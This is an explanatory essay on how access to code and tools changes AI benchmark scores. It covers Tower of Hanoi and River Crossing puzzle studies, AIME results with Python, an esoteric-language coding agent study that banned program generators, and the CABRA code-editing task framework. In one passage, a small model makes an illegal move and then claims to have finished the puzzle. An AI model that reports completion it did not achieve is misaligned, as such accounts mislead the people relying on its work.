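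The models' accuracy was high on small puzzles and fell to almost zero on larger ones. In Tower of Hanoi, the drop began at seven or eight disks. Near that point, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their output limit. When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution algorithm in the prompt, the models failed at about the same puzzle size as before.

### The length of the answer and the length of the program

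To move n disks, a player moves the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the n − 1 disks back on top of it. Each added disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks need 2^n − 1 moves. Five disks need 31 moves, 10 need 1,023, 15 need 32,767 and 20 need 1,048,575.

The program that prints these moves stays the same length:

```python
def hanoi(n, start, spare, goal):
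    if n > 0:
        hanoi(n - 1, start, goal, spare)
        print(n, start, goal)
        hanoi(n - 1, spare, start, goal)

hanoi(15, 0, 1, 2)
```

A model that has written a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 10 disks could solve it with 20 by changing one number in the program, whereas writing out the solution move by move would take about a thousand times as many moves as it did for 10 disks.

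### Output limits and impossible crossings

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* by Lawsen (2025), who credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The paper argues that the models had run into output length limits. At about 10 tokens per move, a budget of 64,000 tokens fits the 12-disk solution but not the 13-disk one. The 15-disk solution would take some 328,000 tokens.

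Shojaee and colleagues later dropped the results for more than 12 disks. But the token limit can't explain failures at eight disks, where the full list has 255 moves and takes about 2,550 tokens. They also found that the first illegal move with eight disks typically came around move 40, long before the model could have run out of tokens.

Lawsen concedes that most models failed well below the limit, but argues that they chose to stop. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". This explanation is fair for a list that breaks off but weak for one that contains an illegal move. *BeyondBench* (2025), another set of reasoning tests, describes such an illegal move by a small model, Qwen3-4B, in the seven-disk puzzle, which takes 127 moves. The model made the illegal move at move 23, continued for another 40 moves, and then stated that all the disks had reached the last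 peg.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the output explanation directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position it had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working in dialogue struggled from four disks, often moving back and forth without end.

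Lawsen's other main objection was correct. Shojaee and colleagues had used a three-person boat in the larger River Crossing puzzles, which makes them unsolvable with six or more pairs, and the models had scored zero on those puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases too, and replied that most of the failures began at three pairs, where a solution takes only 11 moves.

Performance on the solvable cases was better than the original results suggested. With a boat for four, any number of pairs can cross. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across this way, which takes up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. A long solution is easy to find if it repeats a simple pattern, so the number of moves is a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is.

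### Asking for the program instead

Lawsen also changed the question, asking several models for a function in the programming language Lua that would print the solution for 15 disks. They answered with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens. He ran too few trials to give percentages, but the result is easy to believe because the program is a standard exercise for beginners.

Shojaee and colleagues argue that writing a program to solve Tower of Hanoi shows nothing about whether a model can follow a set of rules, because models have probably seen that program many times in training. They compare the test to a mathematics exam in which students have to integrate by hand. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method.

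The software engineer Sean Goedecke finds it unsurprising that putting the Tower of Hanoi algorithm in the prompt didn't help the models, since they already know it. Shojaee and colleagues answer that providing the algorithm didn't help with Checker Jumping either, where the algorithm is less familiar.

Both sides largely agree that the models know how to solve Tower of Hanoi, but they disagree about whether writing out every move without code tests reasoning. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) argues that the ban on code turns a problem solver into a "human simulator" who copies out thousands of steps, and that the models lacked a way to carry out the solution they knew.

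### The same puzzles with a Python tool

Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn’t an Illusion*, ran the four puzzles again with and without Python, five times at each size. They also included a condition in which the model wrote code and then had to trace through it itself, with no interpreter. The results for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 show how much depended on who ran the code:

| Runs solved out of five | No tools | Model traces its own code | Python runs the code |
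|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, 7 disks | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Tower of Hanoi, 9 disks | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Tower of Hanoi, 13 disks | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Checker Jumping, 3 of each colour | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blocks World, 5 blocks | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Blocks World, 13 blocks | 0 | 1 | 5 |

Writing the Tower of Hanoi procedure as code did not improve DeepSeek-R1's results until an interpreter executed it. With Python, all four models in the study solved every size of the puzzle, including two that do no extended reasoning. A benchmark that allowed code would therefore not show which of them reasons better, at least on this puzzle.

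The models did differ on Blocks World. With Python, the two reasoning models solved it every time, while DeepSeek-V3 succeeded in one run out of five and the ordinary version of Qwen 3 in two. These scores were the same at every size from three to 13 blocks, as would be expected if each program worked either at every size or at none. With code, the score depended on whether the model could devise a correct method, and no longer on the size of the puzzle.

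No model solved Checker Jumping at any size, with or without Python. This is odd because the puzzle has only 140 possible arrangements with three checkers of each colour, so even a crude search would find the answer. The models probably wrote faulty programs or reported their moves incorrectly.

The River Crossing scores warrant even more caution. Song and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 with Python solved four out of five runs with 7, 9, 11 and 13 pairs. They say they kept the original boat sizes, but those puzzles have no solution with a boat that holds three. Either the boat was larger than they say or the checker accepted wrong answers.

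Khan and colleagues give a smaller but more informative account of River Crossing. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed the version with five pairs and a boat that holds three, and it sometimes declared solvable puzzles "logically impossible". With Python, both o4-mini and the older GPT-4o solved the versions with two to five pairs, usually with a program that tried every possible sequence of crossings, shortest first.

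That method is too slow for 20 pairs and a boat for four, so the models had to find a pattern. GPT-4o wrote a program based on a faulty pattern and submitted its invalid output. The other model, o4-mini, also started with a faulty idea, but it simulated the crossings, found that they failed, switched to moving people in pairs, and checked the new plan before answering. This is one case with two models, so it can't establish much about either. But it does show o4-mini using a program to test its own idea, a kind of reasoning that a ban on code would have hidden.

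### Knowing the procedure and carrying it out

A test with code asks whether a model can find a correct procedure. A test without code also asks whether it can carry the procedure out, hundreds or thousands of times, without a slip. The arithmetic of the second task is harsh. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and errors are independent, it completes the puzzle with probability

p^(2^n − 1)

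If a model makes each move correctly with probability p = 0.999, it would solve 7 disks 88% of the time, 10 disks 36% of the time and 12 disks less than 2% of the time. Its accuracy per move stays the same, but each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and so the number of chances to make a mistake.

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles and again found abrupt drops in accuracy, often of more than 50%. They interpret a gradual decline as a sign of real algorithmic reasoning and an abrupt one as a sign of pattern matching. But they also give the formula above, which predicts an abrupt decline for any model that makes occasional mistakes, so the shape of the curve alone can't show which of the two a model is doing.

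The formula with a fixed p doesn't fit all of Apple's data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect at five disks, which take 31 moves. At eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40. The same error rate would have spoiled about half of the five-disk solutions, so the error rate per move seems to have risen with the size of the puzzle.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a reason. They suggest that small errors build up as a model processes many similar tokens, and that it writes a wrong token once the total error passes a threshold. Their formula for accuracy uses the length of the task, c, and two numbers fitted to each model and prompt: a noise rate, r, and the number of plausible ways to go wrong, q. When q is 2, it reduces to

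accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r·c²))

When the length is such that r·c² = 1/4, accuracy is 98%. Doubling the length once lowers accuracy to 63%, twice to 22% and three times to 6%. In Tower of Hanoi, three doublings would take three more disks. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight repetitive tasks with about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of them well, but showed systematic errors on some and failed completely on one. They present the formula as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses.

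If the errors come from length, a designer should be able to remove them without letting the model write code. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this with 20 disks. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that does no extended reasoning, and made new calls to it for each move. Each prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model replied with the next move and the new position. A surrounding program discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted, counted each remaining reply as a vote, and kept sampling until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

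The voting does most of the work here. If a correct reply competes with one wrong reply, a lead of k votes picks the correct one with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the chance of a wrong choice is about one in a billion per move, or about 0.1% over the whole puzzle. Without voting, the same model would almost certainly fail within the first several thousand moves.

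Meyerson and colleagues know that a short program could solve the puzzle, but they say they want to learn how far a system of language models can extend a chain of dependent steps. That is a reasonable defence, but the success belongs to the whole system, because the developers' program kept track of the long history so that the model never had to. A rule that stops an agent from writing code would have allowed this harness, just as it would allow the loops that label one text at a time.

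The results also depended on the puzzle. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried the same approach on Checker Jumping, with the strategy in the prompt and no tools. They found a few positions where o4-mini was wrong more than half the time, so adding votes made the wrong move more likely to win. When the model instead looked eight moves ahead at difficult points, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 13 checkers of each colour, and GPT-5.2 solved 80% with 17, which take 323 moves. On this puzzle, a good strategy and a careful harness achieved more than Python had in Song and colleagues' tests, though the comparison is loose because those tests used weaker models.

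### How a short program can answer an exam question

Tower of Hanoi already has a well-known solution. Competition mathematics is a harder case because the model must first work out what to compute.

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, or AIME, is an exam for strong high-school students. Its two versions each year have 15 problems apiece, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The first problem of the 2025 exam asks for the sum of all whole-number bases b greater than 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base b these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7, so one line of Python is enough:

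```python
print(sum(b for b in range(10, 10000) if (9*b + 7) % (b + 7) == 0))
```

The program prints 70, the correct answer. A student without a computer would notice that 9b + 7 equals 9(b + 7) − 56, so b + 7 can divide 9b + 7 only if it also divides 56. Since b is greater than 9, b + 7 must be 28 or 56, which makes b either 21 or 49. This argument also shows that no larger base works. The program doesn't show this because it checks bases only up to 9,999, an arbitrary limit, but only the final number counts on the exam.

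This kind of search solves many problems about counting, divisibility or remainders. In a geometry problem, a program can often calculate a length numerically and round the result to a whole number. Other problems have too many cases to try, so the model must simplify them before code is useful. Python therefore makes some AIME problems trivial but leaves others nearly as hard.

Even so, AIME with Python tests more than Tower of Hanoi with Python. Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that tools become valuable when the algorithm is unknown and the model has to develop one. Translating an unfamiliar problem into the right program fits that description, at least when the translation is harder than it was here.

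Using code can weaken the reasoning behind a model's answer. *From Proof to Program* (2025) compared models with and without tools and found that tools raised final accuracy by up to 19.3 percentage points. But the models with tools often relied too much on the tool's output and gave shallower reasoning, which became less coherent the more they called the tool. A benchmark that marks only final answers would detect the higher accuracy but not the weaker reasoning.

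### OpenAI's scores in April 2025

When OpenAI (2025) introduced its models o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, it reported that with a Python interpreter, o4-mini scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME and o3 scored 98.4%. These scores are averages for a single attempt. When OpenAI took the most common answer from eight attempts, both models scored 100%.

Codesota's *AIME 2025* leaderboard lists o4-mini at 92.7%, its score without Python. With Python it scored 99.5%, a gain of 6.8 points, or about two of the 30 problems. The difference looks larger when measured by errors, which fell from 7.3% to 0.5%.

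OpenAI said that access to a computer "meaningfully reduces the difficulty" of the exam and warned readers not to compare these results with those of models without tools. The warning was needed because o4-mini scored 99.5% with the interpreter and about 93% without it. A reader who compared the higher score with another model's 93% could have mistaken the effect of the interpreter for a difference in mathematical ability.

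Access to the interpreter can also change how models rank. OpenAI's chart for its open-weight gpt-oss models shows the smaller model scoring 98.7% on AIME 2025 with tools and the larger one 97.9%. The larger model led 80.1% to 71.5% without tools on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The two exams cover different subjects, so Python may not fully explain the reversal. Both models also scored so close to 100% on AIME that the result gives little reason to prefer the smaller one for mathematics.

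### Tool access in current scores

That chart marks each exam "With Tools" or "Without Tools", which is the minimum a reader needs to interpret the scores. But it doesn't give both scores for the same exam, so a reader can't work out how much the tools affected the score.

Labelling is often poorer than this. Codesota lists several models from 2026 with AIME 2025 scores between 93.1% and 99.9%, and marks them as unverified. Its table has no column for tool access, whereas the ARC Prize Foundation declares any exception to its ban on code. Kimi-K2.5 has 96.1% and Step-3.5-Flash has 97.3%, but if only one of them used Python, the 1.2-point difference wouldn't show which is better at mathematics.

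A search found no 2026 model reports that give AIME scores both with and without tools, so the actual gap is unknown. A model that scores 97.3% without Python can gain at most 2.7 points from it, which is less than one problem out of 30. Tool access has therefore become less important on this exam for the best models, but it still matters for smaller models and for comparing new scores with old ones.

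Tools can make a bigger difference on harder exams. FrontierMath, a benchmark of much more difficult problems, provided an early example in 2025, when OpenAI's o3-mini scored 32% on it with a Python tool. Scores have risen a great deal since, but that one is still hard to compare with the score of a rival model tested without Python. The rival might have done worse because it lacked the tool, and finding out would require testing it with Python too.

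## Writing Brainfuck by hand: an experiment that banned code generators

Researchers seldom run the same agents on the same problems both with and without code. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) did so with little-used programming languages in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*. Their two strongest agents did well by writing Python programs that printed the answer in the required language. When the researchers banned this, both agents solved fewer than half as many problems in one of the languages, and the gap between them almost disappeared.

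The problems come from *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026), a benchmark that two of the three researchers had built earlier. It asks models to solve 80 short programming problems in five "esoteric" languages, which are deliberately strange in design. The problems range from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. The best models solved all 80 in Python, but no model solved more than 11.2% in any of the esoteric languages.

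Sharma and Chopra chose these languages because models are unlikely to have seen much of them in training. GitHub has about 685,000 projects tagged as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 86 as Befunge-98.

### Why Brainfuck and Befunge-98 are hard to write

Brainfuck has eight commands, each a single character, and no variables or functions. A program works on a long row of cells, each of which holds a number from 0 to 255, and a pointer marks the current cell. The commands `>` and `<` move the pointer, `+` and `-` change the current cell by one, `,` reads a character and `.` prints one. Commands between `[` and `]` repeat until the current cell is zero. This program adds two single-digit numbers:

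```
,>,[-<+>]++++++++[-<------>]<.
```

The program reads the digits into two neighbouring cells and then empties the second cell into the first, one unit at a time. Computers store the character "2" as 50 and "3" as 51, each 48 more than the digit, so the program subtracts 48 (eight times six) before it prints the result.

For the input "23" the program prints 5. For "75" it prints "<", the character stored as 60, because it can't print a two-digit number. A program that handles longer numbers has to read, store and print every digit separately. The programmer has to remember what each cell holds and where the pointer is, because one `>` too many makes every later command act on the wrong cell.

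Befunge-98 can read and print whole numbers, and `&&+.@` is enough to add two of them. It is difficult because the code sits on a two-dimensional grid, and execution can move across it in four directions. A program that chooses between two cases may send execution up or down into another row. Inserting one character into that row shifts everything after it sideways, so execution may land on the wrong command.

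### Six agents and 80 problems

For the agent study, Sharma and colleagues dropped Unlambda, one of the five languages, because its interpreter was slow. They kept Brainfuck, Befunge-98, Whitespace (whose programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks) and Shakespeare (whose programs read like plays).

In each language, an agent worked through the 80 problems in a fixed order in one long session and kept its files between problems. It could test programs on its own inputs without limit, then submit up to three programs per problem. A problem counted as solved only if one of them passed all six hidden tests. After a failed submission, the agent learned how many tests the program had passed, but not what the tests were. The prompt explained the language and its common pitfalls but did not suggest a strategy.

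The agents varied enormously in how many of the 80 problems they solved ("xhigh" is a setting for how much the model reasons):

| Agent | Brainfuck | Befunge-98 | Shakespeare | Whitespace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 79 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 | 64 | 70 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 64 | 56 | 80 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 11 | 17 | 71 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 65 |
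| Kimi K2.5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 25 |

The six agents' averages differ by 88.4 percentage points in this experiment, compared with only 6.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in Python projects.

The scores are stable. Each agent's scores varied by at most two problems across its three sessions in each language. Claude and GPT ran in different harnesses, but when Sharma and colleagues moved the two strongest agents to a third harness for Brainfuck and Befunge-98, each solved only one or two fewer problems per language.

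### A program that writes the program

Metaprogramming means writing a program in a familiar language whose output is a program in the required language. Both of the strongest agents did this on Brainfuck and Befunge-98 without any instruction to do so. Their Brainfuck generators were built on the same idea as this stripped-down version:

```python
code, pos = "", 0

def goto(cell):
    global code, pos
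    code += ">" * (cell - pos) + "<" * (pos - cell)
    pos = cell

def add(src, dst):
    global code
    goto(src); code += "[-"
    goto(dst); code += "+"
    goto(src); code += "]"
```

When the pointer is on cell 1, `add(1, 0)` produces `[-<+>]`, the loop from the earlier example. The same function works for cells 35 and 4, and the agent never has to count the arrows. The real generators also named the cells and had functions for arithmetic on long numbers. If a generated program failed, the agent could fix the generator and run it again.

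Opus wrote its first three Brainfuck programs by hand. They did simple tasks, such as printing a greeting, and were 5 to 115 bytes long. The fourth problem, E04, asks for the sum of two integers, which may be negative or have several digits. Opus submitted a 1,884-byte program that failed. It then wrote a Python library that generated a 24,500-byte program, which passed all six tests. Opus used the library for the rest of the session.

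Sharma and colleagues describe the failed program as hand-written. But they also print excerpts from a transcript, attributed to a separate run with looser rules, in which Opus starts using a Python generator before its first attempt at E04. That attempt fails because Opus stored each number in a single cell and did not handle minus signs. The successful program is exactly 24,500 bytes long in both accounts, so they may well describe the same run. If the transcript is the correct account, Opus solved E04 by fixing a badly designed generator, and the result is not evidence that writing by hand was the problem.

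Later problems took fewer tokens because Opus could reuse the library. On the first 20 Befunge-98 problems, Opus used roughly half as many tokens as Sonnet. In the transcript, when Opus has to find the least common multiple of two numbers, it plans to combine its existing code for multiplication and the greatest common divisor.

### How the ban worked

The ban was a diagnostic experiment, and the scores in the table above come from sessions without it. Sharma and colleagues applied it only to Opus and GPT-5.4 xhigh, with two sessions for each language.

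The researchers enforced the ban mainly by removing the agents' shell and any other tool that could run a generator. In a short preamble to the prompt, they also told the agent to write directly in the required language and listed the file types it could submit (only .bf files for Brainfuck). They warned that a submission would fail if the workspace contained a generator script.

An agent could still plan in its reasoning with named cells and reusable pieces. But the agent itself had to write every character of the Brainfuck program, much like a model that has to list each move in Tower of Hanoi.

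In a related experiment, Sharma and colleagues allowed generators but specified the language the agent had to write them in. The Brainfuck scores from both experiments, out of 80, are:

| Language allowed for generators | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 xhigh | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 64 | 79 | 15 |
| JavaScript | 63 | 77 | 14 |
| Rust | 55 | 79 | 24 |
| None | 27 | 29 | 2 |

The agents did almost as well with JavaScript as with Python, so the benefit doesn't depend on Python. Opus solved nine fewer problems with Rust, perhaps because Rust's compiler rejects many programs that Python would run. GPT-5.4 solved no fewer with Rust.

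Sharma and colleagues also report drops of tens of percentage points on Befunge-98, where Opus had solved 64 problems and GPT-5.4 had solved 80. They give the scores under the ban only in a chart.

Removing the shell probably did more than stop the generators. In the ordinary protocol, agents run the interpreter from the shell and can write a script to test a program on many inputs at once. Sharma and colleagues say they kept everything else the same, but they don't explain how agents ran the interpreter without a shell. If testing became harder, that caused some of the drop. A cleaner experiment would keep the shell and reject only generated programs, though this rule would be harder to enforce.

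Sharma and colleagues report on their project page that the ban barely affected results in Whitespace and Shakespeare, which they say the agents already solved without a generator. But in the paper they describe Opus writing an 84-line generator before its first Whitespace problem and using it from the first submission. If the ban still made little difference, Opus didn't need that generator. Logs that show an agent relying on code are therefore weak evidence that it needs the code.

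### Why the gap between the agents shrank

Opus and GPT-5.4 were effectively tied on Brainfuck under the ban, since the two-problem gap between them was no larger than the difference between two sessions of the same agent. GPT-5.4's 15-problem lead when generators were allowed seems to have come almost entirely from building better generators.

Code had the opposite effect in Tower of Hanoi, where the differences between models disappeared with Python because they could all write the short program. A Brainfuck generator that handles signed numbers of any length takes much more work, and the agents differed in how well they could build one. So whether a ban on code hides or reveals differences between models depends on how hard the code is to write.

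Even under the ban, the strongest agents, Opus and GPT-5.4, each solved more than twice as many Brainfuck problems as Sonnet, which solved only 12 when it was free to use generators. Sharma and colleagues didn't test Sonnet or the weaker agents under the ban, so the full ranking for writing by hand is unknown.

### Comparison with the original benchmark

GPT-5.4 xhigh also took the original test, in which a model wrote programs without agent tools. Sharma and Chopra found that it solved 2 of the 80 Brainfuck problems from the documentation alone, and 5 when it could revise its program up to five times using the interpreter's feedback.

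The same model solved 29 problems as an agent under the ban. It could now test its code any number of times, keep notes and files, and build on earlier problems. Allowing generators added another 50. The prompts and feedback also differed between the two studies, so these increases are only rough estimates of what each change contributed.

The benchmark's web page, *EsoLang-Bench*, overstated what the low scores showed when it presented them as evidence that models generate code by relying on memorised training data rather than by reasoning about programs. GPT-5.4 could solve almost every problem when it had unlimited test runs, up to three submissions and the freedom to write Python, so its score of 2 was a poor measure of how well it could reason about an unfamiliar language. It also scored 29 under the ban, well above what the original test had suggested it could write directly.

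### Giving weaker agents the idea or the tools

Weaker agents might fail because they never think of writing a generator, or because they can't build one that works. Sharma and colleagues tested this by giving three weaker agents help based on the strongest agents' sessions.

One version of the help was written advice. For Brainfuck, it told the agent to treat Python as a compiler, store each number as a row of decimal digits with a separate cell for the sign, and fix the generator rather than patch its output. The other version added a small library of working code. The Brainfuck library had functions for assigning cells, doing arithmetic on rows of digits and printing the result. Neither version contained any solved problems. The scores are again out of 80:

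| Agent and language | No help | Advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Haiku 4.5, Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5, Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The advice was detailed but barely helped. Agents usually accepted the strategy, then wrote generators that produced faulty code or went back to patching the Brainfuck by hand. With the library, Sonnet matched Opus's score of 64 on Brainfuck, so it could evidently already solve most of these problems if someone else built the tools. Haiku could not combine the library's parts into working programs.

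The library may have helped more here than it would elsewhere. It came from agents that had worked through the same 80 problems, so it contained the functions those problems need. Problems that need other functions would be a stricter test of whether Sonnet could extend the library.

The Befunge-98 result also needs a different explanation, because the only code in that library was a simulator, which runs Befunge-98 programs but doesn't generate them. GPT-5.4 mini improved from 11 to 64 with the library, although it already had unlimited use of an interpreter. Perhaps the simulator helped because the agent could edit it and call it from its own scripts. The gain is evidence for the value of a good testing tool, but only weak evidence about generators.

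### Which of these abilities to score

With generators banned, a Brainfuck score mostly reflects how well an agent keeps track of cells and pointer positions while it writes a long string of symbols. If the agent may use generators, the score mostly reflects whether it can design, debug and reuse a tool. Supplying the library removes much of the design work and tests whether the agent can combine existing parts.

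Sharma and colleagues want to know how agents cope with languages they have rarely seen, such as a company's internal language or configuration format. Generators should be allowed for that purpose, because a generator is a small compiler, and programmers have long used compilers to avoid writing machine code by hand. An employer who needs a working program also has little reason to care that a Python script generated it.

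Writing code directly matters more when people have to maintain it. A colleague can't change one detail of a 24,500-byte Brainfuck file without the generator, and a company might not want a private Python library to become the only way to edit its configuration files. A benchmark could test the ability to write maintainable code better by asking for short, readable programs than by banning generators.

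A ban would also make the benchmark harder. GPT-5.4 xhigh failed only one of 320 problems across the four languages, so the ordinary test can barely distinguish better agents. Brainfuck without generators would leave 51 problems unsolved, but the extra difficulty would come from bookkeeping that few users need an agent to do.

The experiment supports only limited conclusions about other agents and tasks. It tested two agents from early 2026, and newer ones may write Brainfuck much better by hand. The problems are short enough for an introductory programming course. Longer problems would be harder to solve by hand, but they would also require more capable generators, so the effect of a ban could be larger or smaller.

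It is also unclear how unfamiliar the languages were to the strongest agents, because their developers don't disclose the training data. That data may include published Brainfuck generators, in which case the agents could have remembered the strategy instead of inventing it. Sharma and colleagues propose designing a new language for future tests, which would rule out earlier exposure to the language but not to the idea of writing a generator.

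## Code-editing tasks that scripts make easy, and a redesign in place of a ban

Sharma and colleagues took away their agents' shell to find out how much of the agents' success came from scripts. In *Code Understanding Is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents*, Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel (2026) also found that agents relied heavily on scripts, this time to edit programs. They kept the shell and designed a new task they expected to be hard to script.

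The three researchers, from Microsoft Research and the University of Maryland, generated their tasks with a framework they call CABRA. They wanted more control than benchmarks based on real projects allow. A bug that needs a long fix is often in a large program and has a complicated cause, so it is hard to know which of the three made an agent fail. CABRA can make a task larger in one respect without changing the others.

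### How CABRA builds its tasks

CABRA starts from a call graph, a diagram of which functions in a program call which others. It turns each point in the graph into a short Python function that does some arbitrary arithmetic and uses the results of the functions it calls. Other versions work on text or arrays instead of single numbers. The model then has to make one of five edits:

- remove every function that the program never uses
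- add a parameter to one function and pass it down through all the functions below it
- add a return value to one function and pass it up through all the functions above it
- move repeated calls to a slow function up into the lowest caller they share, so that the program makes the call only once
- move a repeated calculation down into the first function that all the places needing it have in common

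Balepur and colleagues enlarged these tasks in four ways. They increased the number of functions to edit, the number of irrelevant functions (a needle-in-a-haystack test for code), the number of steps needed to work out which part of the program runs, or the number of extra instructions. Each took six values from 5 to 200. With three types of program and 20 instances of every combination, this gave 6,840 tasks. (Extra instructions make no sense when the edit is a deletion, so they left that combination out.)

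A grading program runs every function on 50 random inputs and compares the results with those of a correct solution. If any function is wrong, the whole task fails.

### One execution in place of 200 steps

In the tasks about which part of a program runs, the code contains two identical blocks, and a function called `check` decides between them. The model should edit only the block that runs. A simplified `check` looks like this:

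```python
def check(x, steps):
    for _ in range(steps):
        x = x // 2 if x % 2 == 0 else 3 * x + 1
    return x % 2 == 0
```

The function halves even numbers, and triples odd numbers and adds one. Starting from 7, five steps give 22, 11, 34, 17 and 52. Since 52 is even, the first block runs. A model that stops one step early would get 17, which is odd, and edit the wrong block.

A model without tools has to work through 200 such steps at the largest size, but an agent can run `print(check(7, 200))`, which is no more work than `print(check(7, 5))`. The number of tokens agents used on these tasks hardly changed with the number of steps.

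The claim that n steps of code require n steps of reasoning is slightly too strong. Starting from 7, this version reaches 1 after 16 steps and then keeps repeating 4, 2, 1, so a model that notices the cycle can skip the remaining steps. CABRA's actual function varies the multiplier and the added number, which makes such cycles harder to rely on.

Agents found scripts for the other tasks too. They used `grep`, a text-search command, to find function names among the irrelevant code. To make edits across many functions, they used Python's `ast` module, which turns a program into a tree that a script can inspect and change. For example, this script lists the functions that a program never uses:

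```python
import ast

tree = ast.parse(open("solution.py").read())
calls = {f.name: {c.func.id for c in ast.walk(f)
                  if isinstance(c, ast.Call)
                  and isinstance(c.func, ast.Name)}
         for f in tree.body if isinstance(f, ast.FunctionDef)}

used, queue = set(), ["main"]
while queue:
    name = queue.pop()
    if name in calls and name not in used:
        used.add(name)
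        queue += calls[name]

print(set(calls) - used)
```

It starts at `main`, follows every call, and prints whatever it never reached. The script is the same for 5 functions and for 200.

### Scores with and without tools

Balepur and colleagues gave the tasks to eight models without tools and to six agents in GitHub Copilot's harness, which has a shell. Each of the four ways of enlarging the tasks lowered the accuracy of the models without tools. The agents stayed close to perfect at almost every size.

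The exception was extra instructions, where every agent except Claude Opus 4.7 did worse at 200. These instructions vary in wording. One asks for a check that a value "is not equal to" 30, another that it "differs from" 30, and a third that it "doesn't equal" −30. A script can apply the rules once the agent has understood them. But a simple pattern match would miss some phrasings, so the agent has more to read as the list grows.

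GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.5 ran both with and without tools. Without tools, both got worse as size increased, but as agents they held steady on everything except instructions, so stronger models in the agent group don't fully explain the gap. At size 200, the largest tested, GPT-5.4 Mini with tools also beat the larger GPT-5.5 without them on everything except instructions. All its runs cost $873, compared with $1,440 for GPT-5.5 without tools.

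Some of the decline without tools probably comes from copying errors. Models without tools had to rewrite the whole program, including up to 200 functions they were supposed to leave alone, and a single mistake anywhere meant failure. An agent could edit only the relevant lines. Balepur and colleagues tried letting models return only their changes, but this lowered accuracy for all but one of the models they tested. Rewriting the whole program was therefore the fairer format, although it adds work that has little to do with finding the right function.

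The agents' near-perfect scores are more reliable. About 11% of the runs used folders shared with other runs, so an agent could have found another agent's work. But when Balepur and colleagues repeated part of the experiment in sealed environments, the results followed the same pattern.

Code can shorten other kinds of work in the same way. *E-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-step tasks in product settings, compared runs with and without a tool for executing code. Without it, agents had to make long series of tool calls that a single block of code could replace with no loss of accuracy.

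### From editing to understanding

CABRA's scores without tools show that banning scripts would have made the large tasks hard again. Its designers instead looked for a kind of difficulty that tools would not remove. To find one, they sorted the agents' tool calls into categories such as reading, analysing, searching and editing.

As tasks grew, agents spent more tokens on reading and analysing in three of the four cases, but they spent more on editing only when there were more instructions. Balepur and colleagues concluded that understanding code was a promising way to make tasks harder. But their analysis category includes scripts like the one above. An agent that runs such a script learns which functions are unused without tracing any calls itself, so it can spend more tokens on analysis without understanding more of the code.

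They then looked for the same pattern in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real bugs, using published trajectories from six models. The number of reading and analysis calls had the strongest correlation with success, at −0.200, so agents tended to make more of these calls on tasks they failed. The correlation for lines edited was −0.159. Based on the squared correlations, the two measures account for about 4% and 2.5% of the variation in success.

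Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that all the correlations are low. The direction of causation is also unclear, because an agent that is stuck may keep reading. When they accounted for differences between the six models, an agent's total token use was the best predictor of failure, ahead of any measure of understanding, which may be because agents do more of everything on hard tasks.

The success labels have problems too. OpenAI, which has stopped using SWE-bench Verified, audited 27.6% of the benchmark's tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions, so some of the "failures" in these trajectories were probably good fixes. The trajectory analysis gave Balepur and colleagues a reason to test understanding directly, but it is weak evidence that poor understanding makes agents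 fail.

### Merging two classes

The new task gives an agent two classes (bundles of code) that each perform one long calculation, most of which is the same in both. The agent has to move the shared part into a parent class that both can use, leaving only the differences in the original two.

In the prompt's example, two classes both double their input and end by multiplying by 10. In between, one adds 3 and the other subtracts 1. A good solution puts the doubling and the multiplication in the parent class and leaves each original class with one line for its own step.

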